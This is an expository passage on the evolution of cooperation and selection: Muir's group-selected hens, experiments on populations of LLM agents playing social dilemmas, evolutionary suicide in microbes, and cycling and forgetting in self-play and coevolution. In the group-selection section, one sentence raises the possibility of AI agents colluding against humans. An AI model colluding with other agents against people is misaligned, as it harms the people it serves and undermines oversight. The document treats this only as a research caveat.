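Breeders can impose selection between groups directly. The poultry geneticist William Muir described the best-known case in *Group Selection for Adaptation to Multiple-Hen Cages* (1996). A hen in a crowded cage may lay well partly because she pecks her cage-mates and keeps them from food. A breeder who picks the best layer from each cage risks breeding from the most harmful bird. Muir instead housed each family of hens with a common father in its own cage and kept or rejected the family as a whole.

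Annual mortality in the group cages fell from 68 per cent in the second generation to 8.8 per cent in the fourth, close to the 9.1 per cent in an unselected line that Muir kept one hen to a cage. Eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237 a year. Most of the increase came from better survival, as the average hen lived for 348 days of the year instead of 169. The rate of laying also rose, from 52 to 68 eggs per 100 days.

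The result fits the condition for cooperation to spread. Cage-mates were sisters or half-sisters and resembled each other, so F was larger than it would have been with hens assigned at random. The harm an aggressive hen caused was also large compared with what she gained. But the unselected line lived in single cages, so it cannot show how much of the improvement in the crowded cages came from changes in conditions between generations.

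*Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents* (2026), by Celiktemel, Eichhorn and colleagues, reports the same contrast in an experiment on system prompts. In Huynh and colleagues' summary, prompts that evolved under selection between individuals collapsed into defection, while those under selection between groups remained prosocial.

### A single society of agents

Earlier work on language-model agents used selection within one society. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had 12 agents play a version of the donation game. Each agent started with 10 units, and the recipient got twice what the donor gave up. After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the process ran for ten generations. No two agents met twice, but donors could see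 how recipients had behaved towards others.

Societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more cooperative, even though an agent that gave to everyone should lose under these rules. A gift costs the donor 1 unit and gives its partner 2, so the donor falls behind the average of the other 11 agents by about 1.2 units. The Claude agents' strategies increasingly punished free-riders by withholding gifts from them, which made an agent's income depend on its own past generosity. Claude societies earned more than Gemini 1.5 Flash societies, which earned more than GPT-4o societies. Runs with the same model also differed, apparently because different strategies happened to arise at the start.

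These results do not isolate the effect of selection. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) reports that cooperation fell over the generations with GPT-4o, and it repeats Vallinder and Hughes's caveat that the changes might come from a bias in how new agents write their strategies. If a model tends to write a more generous strategy than the ones it has just read, cooperation rises even when survival is random. In the Price equation, this effect is part of the term for change between parent and copy, not the covariance term. A run with randomly chosen survivors would separate this bias from selection.

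### Groups of four and groups of 64

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied a much larger population and varied the size of its groups. Its method builds on *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025), which studied the two-player repeated prisoner's dilemma. A language model writes a strategy in ordinary language and then translates it into code. The code plays the games, so the researchers do not need to query the model every round.

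Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote the strategies. For each game, each model wrote 512 strategies with instructions to serve the group, which the paper calls Collective, and 512 with instructions to serve itself, which it calls Selfish. There are six variants, one for each combination of model and instruction.

The population consisted of 512 simulated users, each with one variant. In every generation, users played in random groups of either 4 or 64 until each had taken part in four games of 20 rounds. Each user then looked at another user chosen at random and was more likely to copy that user's variant if its payoff was higher. Rare mutations changed the model or the instruction. The three games were a linear public good with a multiplier of 2, a collective-risk game in which half of the group had to contribute, and a common pool from which players could harvest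 more or less. The results below are averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations in 100 runs. Welfare runs from 0 per cent, the worst total payoff possible in the game, to 100 per cent, the best.

| Game | Group size | Welfare | Share of Collective variants | Most common variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public good | 4 | 65% | 40% | Gemini Selfish, 27% |
| Public good | 64 | 4% | 11% | GPT Selfish, 65% |
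| Collective risk | 4 | 57% | 18% | GPT Selfish, 38% |
| Collective risk | 64 | 23% | 9% | GPT Selfish, 80% |
| Common pool | 4 | 91% | 56% | Gemini Collective, 43% |
| Common pool | 64 | 15% | 19% | Claude Selfish, 38% |

Selfish variants dominated in groups of 64, and welfare was low in all three games. In groups of four, Collective variants did better, especially in the public good and the common pool. Willis and colleagues suggest that selection between groups is the likely reason. A small group has a fair chance of containing only Collective agents, and if such groups do much better than others, users will copy their members.

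That explanation is incomplete for the public good, because smaller groups nearly halve the disadvantage of contributing but do not reverse it. In a population of 512 with random groups of four, F is about 0.25. An agent that always contributes gives up 1 unit and gains 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 from living among more contributors, so it ends each round half a unit behind. In groups of 64, F is only about 0.014, and the agent ends each round 0.97 units behind.

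Repeated play probably accounts for some of the rest. The strategies could respond to how many players had cooperated in the previous round, and the Collective strategies of Claude and GPT roughly followed the rule of cooperating if at least one of three opponents had done so. A player who defects against agents that follow such rules can lose future benefits, and one player's choice influences the others more in a group of four than in a group of 64. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* draws on a similar theory, in which repeated interaction and competition between groups consistently sustain cooperation only when combined.

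If payoffs had no influence on copying, mutation would make the two instructions equally common on average, so the baseline for the share of Collective variants is 50 per cent. Even in groups of four, selection still worked somewhat against Collective instructions in the public good, where their share was 40 per cent. It favoured them only in the common pool, where their share was 56 per cent.

The labels "Selfish" and "Collective" do not fully describe how the strategies behave. In the public good game, Gemini's Selfish strategies cooperated often enough that groups made up only of them had good welfare. Group size also affects welfare directly. In the common pool game, groups of 64 made up only of Gemini's Collective strategies achieved 50 per cent of the possible welfare range. Some of the drop in welfare from groups of four to groups of 64 would therefore have occurred even if the variants'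 shares had not changed.

Willis and colleagues found that the number of games per generation made little difference. The strength of selection did affect the results, but larger groups still carried the greater risk. They intend the work to show where imitation tends to lead, not to forecast what will happen. The simulated users have no brand loyalty or switching costs, and the agents cannot communicate or recognise each other.

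### Why a small group can help or hurt

Huynh and colleagues kept six players at a table and found the worse outcome when they reduced the population to a single table. Willis and colleagues kept the population at 512 and found the worse outcome when the groups within it were larger. The results are compatible because the first study varied population size and the second varied group size, a difference that F reflects.

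| | Group size | Population | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huynh and colleagues, one table | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Huynh and colleagues, smallest population in which Gemini wins | 6 | 7 | 0.03 |
| Huynh and colleagues, larger population | 6 | 30 | 0.14 |
| Willis and colleagues, large groups | 64 | 512 | 0.01 |
| Willis and colleagues, small groups | 4 | 512 | 0.25 |

In both papers, outcomes are better when F is higher, at least at moderate and high risk. A small group helps when its members compete with many people outside it. If they compete only with each other, each member's rivals are the same people who benefit from its contribution.

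The F at which the outcome changes depends on the ratio of benefit to cost. In Huynh and colleagues' game, an F of 0.03 is enough to change the outcome when the risk is 0.9. A player who skips one payment of 2 units can make each of the other five players lose most of their savings, so even a small tendency for payers to be grouped together outweighs the 2 units saved. In Willis and colleagues' experiment, the public good has a multiplier of only 2, and even an F of 0.25 is too low for unconditional contributors.

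Networks can have a similar effect to groups when agents interact mostly with their neighbours. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, prompts evolved for 100 generations in a population of 50 GPT-4o agents that played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation persisted on every network in the experiment, but its stability depended heavily on the network's structure.

### When selection between groups fails

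For selection between groups to offset selection within them, groups must differ, pass on their differences, and reproduce often enough. Large groups formed at random rarely differ much, and groups that break up and re-form without regard to earlier membership lose their differences.

The conflict between the two levels of selection is easiest to follow in microbes. Biologists want to breed microbial communities that break down waste or produce vitamins. To do this, they grow several communities, choose the best and use it to seed the next set. Lee, Shou and Park (2025) note in *The success of artificial selection for collective composition* that such experiments have often had unimpressive results, and they use simulations and mathematics to find out when the method can work.

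The communities contain fast-growing and slow-growing cells. This is common in biotechnology, because cells engineered to make a product usually grow more slowly, and mutations that break the added machinery make them grow faster. Each cycle starts with ten communities of 1,000 cells. After a period of growth, the experimenter picks the community whose mix is closest to a target and uses it to found the next ten. The share of fast cells rises in every community during growth, but the choice of community can move the mix back toward the target.

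The method can reach a target of 90 per cent fast cells from any starting mix. It can never reach a target of 50 per cent, and the communities settle at about 70 per cent wherever they start. It can reach a target of 10 per cent only if the communities start with few fast cells.

The reason is that the rise in fast cells within communities and the effect of choosing between communities change at different rates as the proportion of fast cells changes. With Lee and colleagues' growth rates, the ratio of fast cells to other cells rises by about 15 per cent per cycle. Starting from 50 per cent, fast cells reach 53.6 per cent on average. The ten communities differ by chance, and the one with the fewest fast cells is typically about 3 points below that average, so choosing it does not quite undo the rise. Starting from 10 per cent, fast cells reach only 11.4 per cent on average, and the community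 with the fewest is typically about 2 points below that, so choosing it more than undoes the rise.

Larger founding populations weaken selection between communities, because chance differences between the communities shrink. With 4,000 founding cells instead of 1,000, the differences would be half as large. The best of ten communities would be only about 1 point below the average in the second case, less than the 1.4 points that the fast cells gain. As the number of founding cells grows, the range of achievable targets narrows until no target is achievable.

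Adding more communities has diminishing benefits. The lowest of 100 random values is further below the average than the lowest of ten, but not ten times further. In this model, a chosen community must also grow for longer to seed 100 others than to seed ten, which gives the fast cells more time to spread.

Lee and colleagues assume unlimited exponential growth and no interaction between the two types of cell. They cite earlier simulations in which communities that used up a shared resource could reach nearly any target mix, because the cells evolved in ways that stabilised the mix. The thresholds of 10, 50 and 70 per cent are therefore specific to the model. The dependence on chance differences between communities is more general. The same dependence on variance between groups appears in the condition bF > c.

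Even when selection between groups succeeds, it favours whatever makes a group do better than other groups, which need not be good for the population. Suppose every group can gain 1 by making the others lose 3. Groups that do so leave more copies than groups that do not, and the mean falls as the practice spreads, as it does with individual defectors in the donation game. People outside the population can also lose. Vallinder and Hughes point out that cooperation between AI agents would be unwelcome if the agents colluded against humans.

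## Shared resources, shrinking populations and extinction

Most of the models so far track each variant's share of the population but not the population's size. Population size matters when members use up food or space that others need, or pollute the environment they share. A variant that spreads can then change the number of members the environment can support, in some cases reducing it to zero.

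### Two variants that crowd each other

Svensson and Connallon set out a model by Smouse in which two variants, A and B, slow each other's growth. If N_A and N_B are their numbers,

dN_A/dt = N_A(r_A − β_AA N_A − β_AB N_B)

dN_B/dt = N_B(r_B − β_BA N_A − β_BB N_B).

Here r is a variant's growth rate without crowding. β_AB is the amount by which one B slows the growth of A, and the other βs follow the same subscript order. The bracketed expression is growth per head, which serves as the payoff. A population of A alone stops growing at r_A/β_AA members.

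Suppose variants A and B each grow at a rate of 1 without competition. Each A lowers A's growth rate by 0.01 and B's by 0.005, while each B lowers A's by 0.03 and B's by 0.02. Alone, A settles at 100 members and B at 50. A few Bs among 100 As grow at a rate of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so B spreads. A few As among 50 Bs grow at a rate of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so A cannot return. Selection therefore replaces A with B, and the population falls from 100 to 50.

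| B's share | Population size at which growth stops | B's growth rate minus A's |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 74 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 62 | 0.46 |
| 75% | 54 | 0.47 |
| 100% | 50 | 0.50 |

Mean payoff barely reflects this loss. It is zero while 100 As are in balance with their surroundings, negative while the population shrinks, and zero again once 50 Bs remain. Svensson and Connallon show that mean growth is zero at every equilibrium in which the population survives, so a fall in mean payoff cannot last in this model. They point to population size as an alternative measure of how well a population does.

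Which variant wins depends on different comparisons from the one that determines whether the population grows or shrinks. When the two growth rates are equal, B can invade if an A slows B less than it slows another A, and B can then keep A out if a B slows A more than it slows another B. Neither condition compares how much As slow each other (0.01) with how much Bs slow each other (0.02), the two numbers that set the population sizes. B would still win if each B slowed other Bs by 0.029, which would reduce the population to about 34, or by 0.005, which would let it grow to 200.

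### When a mixture supports more members

Competition between variants can also leave a population larger, most clearly when they live on different resources. Suppose that each of two variants would reach 100 members alone. If neither slows the other's growth, they reach 200 together. If each member slows the other variant's growth half as much as its own variant's, they reach 133 together. Frequency dependence keeps both variants in the population, because a rare variant faces less competition than a common one.

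Svensson and Connallon add that a lasting mixture is larger than a population without variation. Their symmetric example supports this, but it is not true in general. In the earlier example, whether the mixture is larger depends on how strongly each B slows A.

| Effect of each B on A | Number of A | Number of B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.015 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| 0.01 | 67 | 33 | 100 |
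| 0 | 100 | 25 | 125 |

B can invade a population of 100 As in every row, but the total rises above 100 only if each B slows A's growth less than another A would. At equilibrium, the crowding that A experiences must equal the effect of 100 As, so the total falls below 100 if each B slows A's growth more than another A would.

### The worst environment wins

Biologists often predict how an organism will evolve by assuming that selection maximises some quantity, such as growth rate or lifetime number of offspring. Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (1996), in *When Does Evolution Optimize?*, worked out when this assumption is justified. They judge a new variant by its growth rate while it is rare, in the environment that the residents have created. This environment is everything outside an individual that affects its survival and reproduction, including other members of the population.

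An *optimisation principle* is a score for each variant such that the variant with the highest score wins, whichever variants are available. Gyllenberg, Metz and Service (2011) point out in *When do optimisation arguments make evolutionary sense?* that without this last condition, anyone could first find the winner and then invent a score that ranks it highest.

Metz and colleagues prove that an optimisation principle exists exactly when a single number can describe each variant and a single number can describe each environment, so that a rare variant X grows in environment E if

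φ(X) + ψ(E) > 0

and declines if the sum is negative. The number φ measures the variant's ability to cope, and ψ measures the quality of the environment. For a variant living in the environment it has created, the sum must be zero, because its numbers are neither growing nor shrinking. The variant with the highest φ therefore leaves the environment with the lowest ψ.

Metz and colleagues call this second rule a *pessimisation principle*. The variant that can persist in the worst environment wins by creating that environment. Gyllenberg and colleagues write that "the worst attainable world remains". For example, if crowding acts only by adding the same death rate to every member, selection maximises that death rate.

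In the earlier example, the 50 Bs are a worse environment than the 100 As. They slow A by 1.5 instead of 1, and B by 1 instead of 0.5. B can just sustain itself among 50 Bs, but A cannot.

The worst environment may have a large or small population. If growth depends only on population size and falls as the population gets larger, the worst environment is the most crowded one, so selection maximises population size. If a single resource limits growth, the worst environment is the one with the least of that resource left, and the population may shrink.

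Suppose a food renews itself at a rate of 100 minus its current level. A thrifty variant needs 1 unit per head to maintain its numbers and can gather that much if the level is at least 10, so its population settles at (100 − 10)/1 = 90. A greedy variant needs 2 units per head but gathers food four times as fast, so it can maintain its numbers at a level of 5. It therefore grows when the level is 10 and eats the food down to 5, which starves the thrifty variant. The population then settles at (100 − 5)/2, or about 48.

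Metz and colleagues give an example in which the population grows but the number of breeders does not. Birds compete for a fixed number of nest sites, and those without a site are lost. With 100 sites, three young per nest and a one-half chance of surviving the winter, 200 birds compete each spring. If a variant with five young per nest takes over, 300 birds compete. Only 100 can breed in either case, so each bird's chance of a site falls from a half to a third.

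Even when selection maximises something, what it maximises depends on how crowding acts. In another of their models, maturing later lets animals reproduce faster as adults, but more of them die before maturing. With death rates without crowding of 0.25 for the young and 0.5 for adults, their formulas give the following ages at maturity.

| Whom crowding kills | Age at maturity that selection favours |
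|---|---|
| Adults only | 5.0 |
| Young and adults equally | 3.6 |
| Young only | 3.2 |

### When no environment is the worst

A pessimisation principle requires that the same ordering of environments apply to every variant, at least in determining whether it grows or declines. This condition often fails when the environment has more than one dimension. Suppose one plant can survive on less nitrogen than another but needs more phosphorus. An environment low in nitrogen but rich in phosphorus suits the first plant better, and one rich in nitrogen but low in phosphorus suits the second better. No single scale from bad to good applies to both, so there is no worst environment for selection to reach.

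Three patterns rule out an optimisation principle:

- Two variants can each invade the other, so they coexist.
- Two variants can each keep the other out, so the one that arrives first stays.
- Three variants form a cycle, as in rock–paper–scissors, in which each can invade the one before it.

No single score can rank each of two coexisting variants above the other, or rank three variants in a cycle. *Necessary and sufficient conditions for the existence of an optimisation principle* (Gyllenberg and Service, 2012) addresses whether a score must exist when such patterns are absent, and the 2011 chapter sets out the result. A score does exist if there are no such patterns, including borderline cases with ties, and a variant's growth rate changes smoothly enough with its own traits and those of the residents.

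An optimisation principle gives a score to each variant, while a potential function gives one to each mix of variants. The hawk–dove game has a potential function that peaks when half the population are hawks, but it has no optimisation principle because each type can invade a population of the other.

According to Kisdi and Geritz (2016), the number of variants that coexist at equilibrium cannot exceed the number of environmental variables through which members of the population affect each other. With one such variable, only one variant normally remains.

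Gyllenberg and colleagues regard optimisation principles as exceptions that appear often in textbooks because simple models are easier to solve. Yet biologists who assume optimisation often predict traits well, because a variant that no rare newcomer can invade has the highest growth rate available in the environment it has created. A biologist who measures that environment in the field can therefore find the variant by calculating which one would grow fastest in it. This method does not predict how the environment will change, so it is of little use for judging the effects of a new fishing policy or a warmer climate.

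### Evolutionary suicide

*Evolutionary suicide*, also called Darwinian extinction or self-extinction, is adaptation that destroys the population in which it occurs. It is more extreme than pessimisation, in which the winning variant can still survive in the environment it creates.

Selection for variants that harm other members can drive a population extinct only if the population collapses abruptly from a substantial size, or if the harm stays just as strong as numbers fall. If members instead affect each other less as they become rarer, and the population shrinks gradually towards zero, its environment becomes almost the same as an empty one. A new variant that can grow in that environment can also maintain a population of its own, so selection leads away from extinction.

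Abrupt collapse is possible when members need each other. In a *strong Allee effect*, a population below some threshold size dies out because its members are too few to help each other enough. Consider microbes that release an enzyme to turn their surroundings into food. Let N be the population as a fraction of the space available, x the typical investment in the enzyme and y one microbe's own investment. Suppose that its growth rate is

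8xN(1 − N) − 0.5 − y.

The first term represents food, which all the microbes share and crowding reduces. A microbe that invests less than the others gets the same food and gives up less for it, so selection lowers x whatever its value.

| Typical investment x | Stable population | Threshold for survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.75 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.60 | 64% | 36% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
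| Below 0.50 | None | None |

As investment falls, the stable size and the threshold approach each other and meet at 50 per cent. By then the population has shrunk by a third. Any further fall in investment leaves no size at which the population can sustain itself, and it disappears. Mathematicians call the meeting point a fold bifurcation, and *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* describes it as a common route to evolutionary suicide, citing Gyllenberg and Parvinen among others.

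*A multi-scale eco-evolutionary model of cooperation* presents a more detailed model of soil microbes, in which selection acts in the same direction. In a large population at a single isolated site, selection always works against enzyme production until the population dies out. In a small population, chance can eliminate a cheater or let a more cooperative mutant take over.

In some models, evolution also leads to extinction less directly. In *Evolution of Site-Selection Stabilizes Population Dynamics*, evolution usually steadies the population, but with a strong Allee effect it can make numbers fluctuate so widely that they fall below the threshold. In the cannibalism paper, a predator that broadens its diet can make room for a competing species, which then wipes out the predator. *Prisoner's Dilemma in Cancer Metabolism* models cells that compete well but release lactic acid. With the chosen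 parameters, once these cells reach about 10 per cent of the population, the acid kills cells faster than they can grow.

Competition for rank can drive a population extinct even without an Allee effect, because there is always a lowest-ranking tenth, however small the population becomes. In a model by Svensson and Connallon, individuals survive best at a certain body size, but the smallest survivors do not breed. Average size therefore rises above the best size for survival, until deaths before breeding cancel the advantage of being large.

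With the illustrative values, a perfectly adapted population grows by about 65 per cent per generation if none of its members are excluded from breeding. If the smallest 5 per cent are excluded, the formulas still give growth of about 35 per cent. If the smallest 10 per cent are excluded, average size settles about five standard deviations above the best size for survival, and the population shrinks by about 8 per cent per generation until it is extinct. The model assumes that the excluded fraction stays the same as numbers fall. If small individuals could breed once there was more room, the decline might stop.

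### Cheaters in a social bacterium

Evolutionary suicide is common in models, but few experiments have examined it. The best-known laboratory cases involve *Myxococcus xanthus*, a soil bacterium. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* describes how tens of thousands of starving cells gather into a fruiting body. A small minority become spores, and the rest die or remain ordinary cells. Cheater strains make few spores on their own but more than their share in a mixed group.

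In *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites*, Fiegna and Velicer (2003) mixed cheaters with the normal strain and put the mixtures through several cycles of starvation, spore formation and germination. Some cheaters persisted, others died out while the normal strain survived, and others caused the whole population to die out.

A mixture can seem healthy for several cycles before it collapses. Suppose, for example, that 10 per cent of cells survive starvation in a pure culture of cooperators, and that the cooperators' survival rate falls in proportion to their share of the population. Cheaters survive at twice the cooperators' rate in any mixture. Between rounds of starvation, the survivors can increase up to 20-fold, but not beyond the original population size.

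| Round of starvation | Cheaters' share beforehand | Cells that survive | Population after regrowth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 7.5% | 100% |
| 2 | 67% | 5.6% | 100% |
| 3 | 80% | 3.6% | 72% |
| 4 | 89% | 2.1% | 30% |
| 5 | 94% | 1.1% | 7% |

The survival rate falls from the start, but regrowth hides the loss for two rounds. A count made only after regrowth would therefore give a late warning.

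Strains can harm each other even when neither is a defective cheater. In *Exploitative and Hierarchical Antagonism in a Cooperative Bacterium* (2005), Fiegna and Velicer took nine strains from distant places, all able to form spores on their own, and tested them in all 36 possible pairs. In most pairs, at least one strain strongly harmed the other. In a majority, the harm went both ways and reduced total spore numbers, sometimes to the point of extinction. A strain's success depended mainly on how it responded to being mixed, not on how many spores it made alone. In Smouse's model too, the variant that reaches the larger population on its own does not necessarily win.

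These experiments show that exploitation can destroy a real population, but not how often this happens in nature. In soil, bacteria from elsewhere can recolonise a patch where a population has died out, which does not happen in a laboratory mixture. The number of individuals that survive each reduction in population size also matters. Kalathera, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Bottleneck size drives the evolution of cooperative traits*, compared severe and mild reductions over repeated cycles. When the reductions were severe, selection favoured only two of four cooperative traits in *Myxococcus*, growth and the formation of fruiting bodies.

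Evidence from the wild is less direct. *Approaches to Macroevolution* lists traits that may benefit individuals while making their species more likely to die out, such as large bodies in mammals and self-fertilisation in plants. A link between a trait and extinction does not by itself show that selection for the trait caused the extinction.

### Feedback that slows the decline

A shrinking population can sometimes turn selection back towards cooperation. Some yeast cells break down sucrose outside the cell, and cheaters eat the resulting sugar without helping to produce it. Technology Networks' *Cheaters lessen colony survival under stress in yeast experiment* reports an experiment by Sanchez and Gore in which the spread of cheaters left less food and reduced the population. The cheaters then lost their advantage, the producers recovered and the population grew again.

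The advantage reverses because producers get first access to the sugar they release. When the population is dense, plenty of sugar is left for cheaters, but when it is sparse, the producers' first access outweighs the disadvantage of producing. In the enzyme example above, all members shared the food equally at every density, so nothing stopped the decline.

Coexistence of this kind can still leave a population vulnerable. *Positive interactions within and between populations decrease the likelihood of evolutionary rescue* uses a model of cooperating yeast to study *evolutionary rescue*, in which a population adapts to a harsher environment in time to avoid extinction. In the model, rescue was extremely unlikely when cheaters were present.

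In other cases, competition between members makes rescue more likely. In Svensson and Connallon's model of body size, the best size for survival can increase each generation. Without competition for rank, the population can keep up with an increase of about 0.10 standard deviations per generation. When the smallest 10 per cent cannot breed, it can keep up with about 0.18, because competition pushes average size in the direction the environment requires. The same competition drives the population extinct if the best size stays constant or decreases.

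## Selection by win rate in self-play and tournaments

In *self-play*, a program trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. In a tournament, entrants play each other and the developer keeps those that win most often. Payoff in both cases is win rate, and since every win is another member's loss, the mean stays at one half whether the members are getting better or worse. Unlike a shrinking population, which an observer can detect by counting members, a decline in ability therefore doesn't show in the population's own results.

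Developers still have good reasons to select by win rate, because a win is easy to score and the opponents become harder as the program improves. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) credits self-play with some of the biggest advances in AI, including programs for backgammon, Go, chess and the video game StarCraft II.

### A winner that lowers the average score

Suppose that variant A beats 80 of the 100 outside opponents in a fixed benchmark and variant B beats 60, but B beats A in 70 per cent of their games. B might have a counter to A's style that is little use against anyone else. Let q be B's share of the population. A member meets an A with probability 1 − q and a B with probability q, so the win rates are

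A: 0.5(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.5 − 0.2q

B: 0.7(1 − q) + 0.5q = 0.7 − 0.2q.

B's advantage is 0.2 whatever the mix of variants, so under the replicator equation B grows from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent in about 46 units of time.

| B's share | A's win rate | B's win rate | Mean win rate | Mean benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.498 | 0.698 | 0.5 | 79.8 |
| 25% | 0.450 | 0.650 | 0.5 | 75.0 |
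| 50% | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.5 | 70.0 |
| 75% | 0.350 | 0.550 | 0.5 | 65.0 |
| 99% | 0.302 | 0.502 | 0.5 | 60.2 |

B's win rate falls as it takes over, because there are fewer As left to beat. In the earlier split of the change in mean payoff, the variance term is 0.04q(1 − q) and the feedback term is −0.04q(1 − q), so they cancel. If B scored 80 and A scored 60, the win rates in the table would be the same, but the benchmark mean would rise as B took over.

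Ratings have the same limitation. The Elo system, which chess organisations use, gives each player a number and predicts results from the difference. A player rated D points above its opponent should score

1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)),

so a win rate of 70 per cent corresponds to a lead of about 147 points. After a game, the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls. If both ratings adjust at the same speed, the two changes are equal and the average rating in a closed pool never moves.

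Elo also assumes that the log-odds of winning satisfy the triangle condition. If B beats A in 70 per cent of games and C beats B in 70 per cent, the system predicts that C will beat A in about 84 per cent. Suppose a developer rates each new champion only by its games against the previous one, and each wins 70 per cent of them. After ten steps, the rating has risen by about 1,470 points, which implies that the latest champion would lose to the original once in about 4,800 games. But if the champions form a cycle of three, the tenth champion plays the same style as the first champion and does not have the predicted advantage over its earliest opponents.

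### Experiments with number games

A *coevolutionary algorithm* evolves programs against opponents that are also evolving. The central difficulty, described in *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025), is that an individual's measured fitness and even its rank can shift drastically as the opponents change, which often leads to cycling, forgetting or a collapse of training.

Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, studied such failures with games simple enough that the experimenter always knows how good each player is, although selection depends only on who wins. Noble's lecture *Co-evolutionary Design II* describes the experiments. In the basic version, each player is a whole number from 0 to 100, and the higher number wins. Two populations of 25 evolve against each other. When each player's score came from contests with 15 opponents, both populations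 rose to the maximum.

When each player faced only one opponent, the populations periodically *disengaged*. Suppose that every number in one population is between 60 and 70 and every number in the other is between 40 and 50. Every member of the stronger population wins and every member of the weaker one loses. Payoffs within each population are then equal, so selection cannot favour a 70 over a 60 or a 50 over a 40. Mutation alone changes the numbers until the ranges overlap again.

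One remedy is to stop rewarding opponents for being as hard as possible. Noble describes work by John Cartlidge on sorting networks, fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list in order. The networks evolve against lists that are difficult to sort, and Cartlidge reduced disengagement by changing the payoff so that a list gained less from defeating every network. The computer scientist Danny Hillis had introduced the task in 1990. His coevolved networks needed 61 comparisons to sort 16 items, compared with 64 for networks evolved against random lists and 60 for the best known design. Because comparisons can be counted directly, his result shows progress beyond success against current opponents.

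Watson and Pollack also gave each player several numbers, each standing for a different skill. In one version, players have ten numbers and a contest depends only on the skill in which the two players differ most. A player with 10 in one skill and 3 in the other nine beats a player with 6 in all ten, even though its total is 37 and the loser's is 60, because it leads by 4 in one skill and trails by only 3 in the rest. Noble reports that populations specialised in a few skills at a time and never produced true generalists.

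In another version, the contest depends on the skill in which the players are *closest*. With two skills, this rule already produces a cycle.

| Player | Skills | Total | Beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 and 5 | 9 | Z |
| Y | 1 and 6 | 7 | X |
| Z | 2 and 4 | 6 | Y |

Ys replace a population of Xs, Zs then replace the Ys, and the total falls from 9 to 7 to 6 before X returns. Each newcomer beats the variant it replaces, so selection cycles through the same strategies while every step seems to be an improvement.

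This rule can also push skill down without a complete cycle. Suppose a mutant gains in one skill, loses in the other, and plays its parent. It wins only if the gain is smaller than the loss, so a winning mutant of this kind has less total skill than its parent. A mutant that gains 1 and loses 4 spreads, while one that gains 4 and loses 1 disappears. Mutants that gain in both skills still win, so whether skill rises or falls overall depends on which mutations arise. Noble reports that in the experiment with ten skills, selection sometimes pushed the players' true skill down, and that random drift was not the cause.

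### Forgetting and standing still

A population *forgets* when it loses an ability that current opponents do not test. If all contests depend on one skill, mutation can erode the others without affecting win rates. The loss shows only when an opponent that uses one of the eroded skills returns. Even an algorithm that has found an unbeatable strategy may lose it. Benford and Lehre derive conditions under which a coevolutionary algorithm reliably keeps a Nash equilibrium after finding one.

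A population can also stop improving while it is still weak, a condition called a *mediocre stable state*. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination* (2025) cites a 1998 paper by Ficici and Pollack on the difficulty of avoiding both this outcome and the collapse of one side. Suppose every member of a chess-playing population opens with a safe sequence that leads to a draw. A sharper opening would be better, but only for a player that also knows how to follow it up. A mutant with the opening alone scores 45 per cent and disappears, so the members keep drawing with each other, even though an outsider that knows both could beat all of them.

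The average win rate can stay at one half whether a population is steadily improving, cycling, forgetting or standing still. With two populations, one side's win rate can rise only if the other's falls, so a rise may mean that the other side has become worse. In 1995, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed distinguishing these cases by saving the best individual from every generation and having each play the saved opponents from all the other generations.

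Bader-Natal and Pollack, in *A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution*, explain how to read the resulting table. Each row is a generation of one population, and each column is a generation of the other. The diagonal holds the contests between contemporaries, which are the only ones that affect selection. Results are comparable only along a row or a column, where one side stays the same. If successive champions play rock, paper, scissors and then repeat the cycle, the sixth champion beats the fifth and the second but loses to the fourth and the first. If the champions had improved steadily, the sixth would beat all five earlier ones.

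Bader-Natal and Pollack object that a table of champions shows little about the rest of the population and misses common failures. They instead average the results of every member against every saved opponent. For 100 generations of two populations of 25, this takes 6.25 million contests rather than about 15,000. Saving only every tenth generation reduces the number to 62,500, but a cycle that repeats every ten generations would go undetected.

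### Yeast that lost to its ancestor

Biologists can rerun contests between generations if they freeze samples of an evolving population. Buskirk, Rokes and Lang (2020), in *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast*, studied one of about 600 yeast populations that had evolved for 1,000 generations. A cell from the end of the experiment had unexpectedly lost to the ancestor in direct competition, so they revived cells from generations 0, 335 and 1,000 and grew them in pairs. They measured fitness as the rate at which the logarithm of the ratio between the two types changed, which is the change in log-odds used earlier.

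| Contest | Advantage of the later cells per generation |
|---|---|
| Generation 335 against 0 | 3.8% |
| Generation 1,000 against 335 | 1.2% |
| Generation 1,000 against 0, if advantages added up | About 5.0% |
| Generation 1,000 against 0, as measured | Often negative |
| Generation 1,000 against 0 without its virus | 4.3% |

The ancestor carried a virus that makes a toxin and protects its host from it. By generation 335, the lineage no longer made the toxin but was still immune. By generation 1,000, it had lost its immunity too. Losing immunity did not hurt it against its contemporaries, which made no toxin, but it was a serious handicap against the ancestor. More ancestors meant more toxin, so the generation-1,000 cells could win if they started out common enough. When Buskirk and colleagues removed the virus from the ancestor, the generation-1,000 cells won whatever their starting share.

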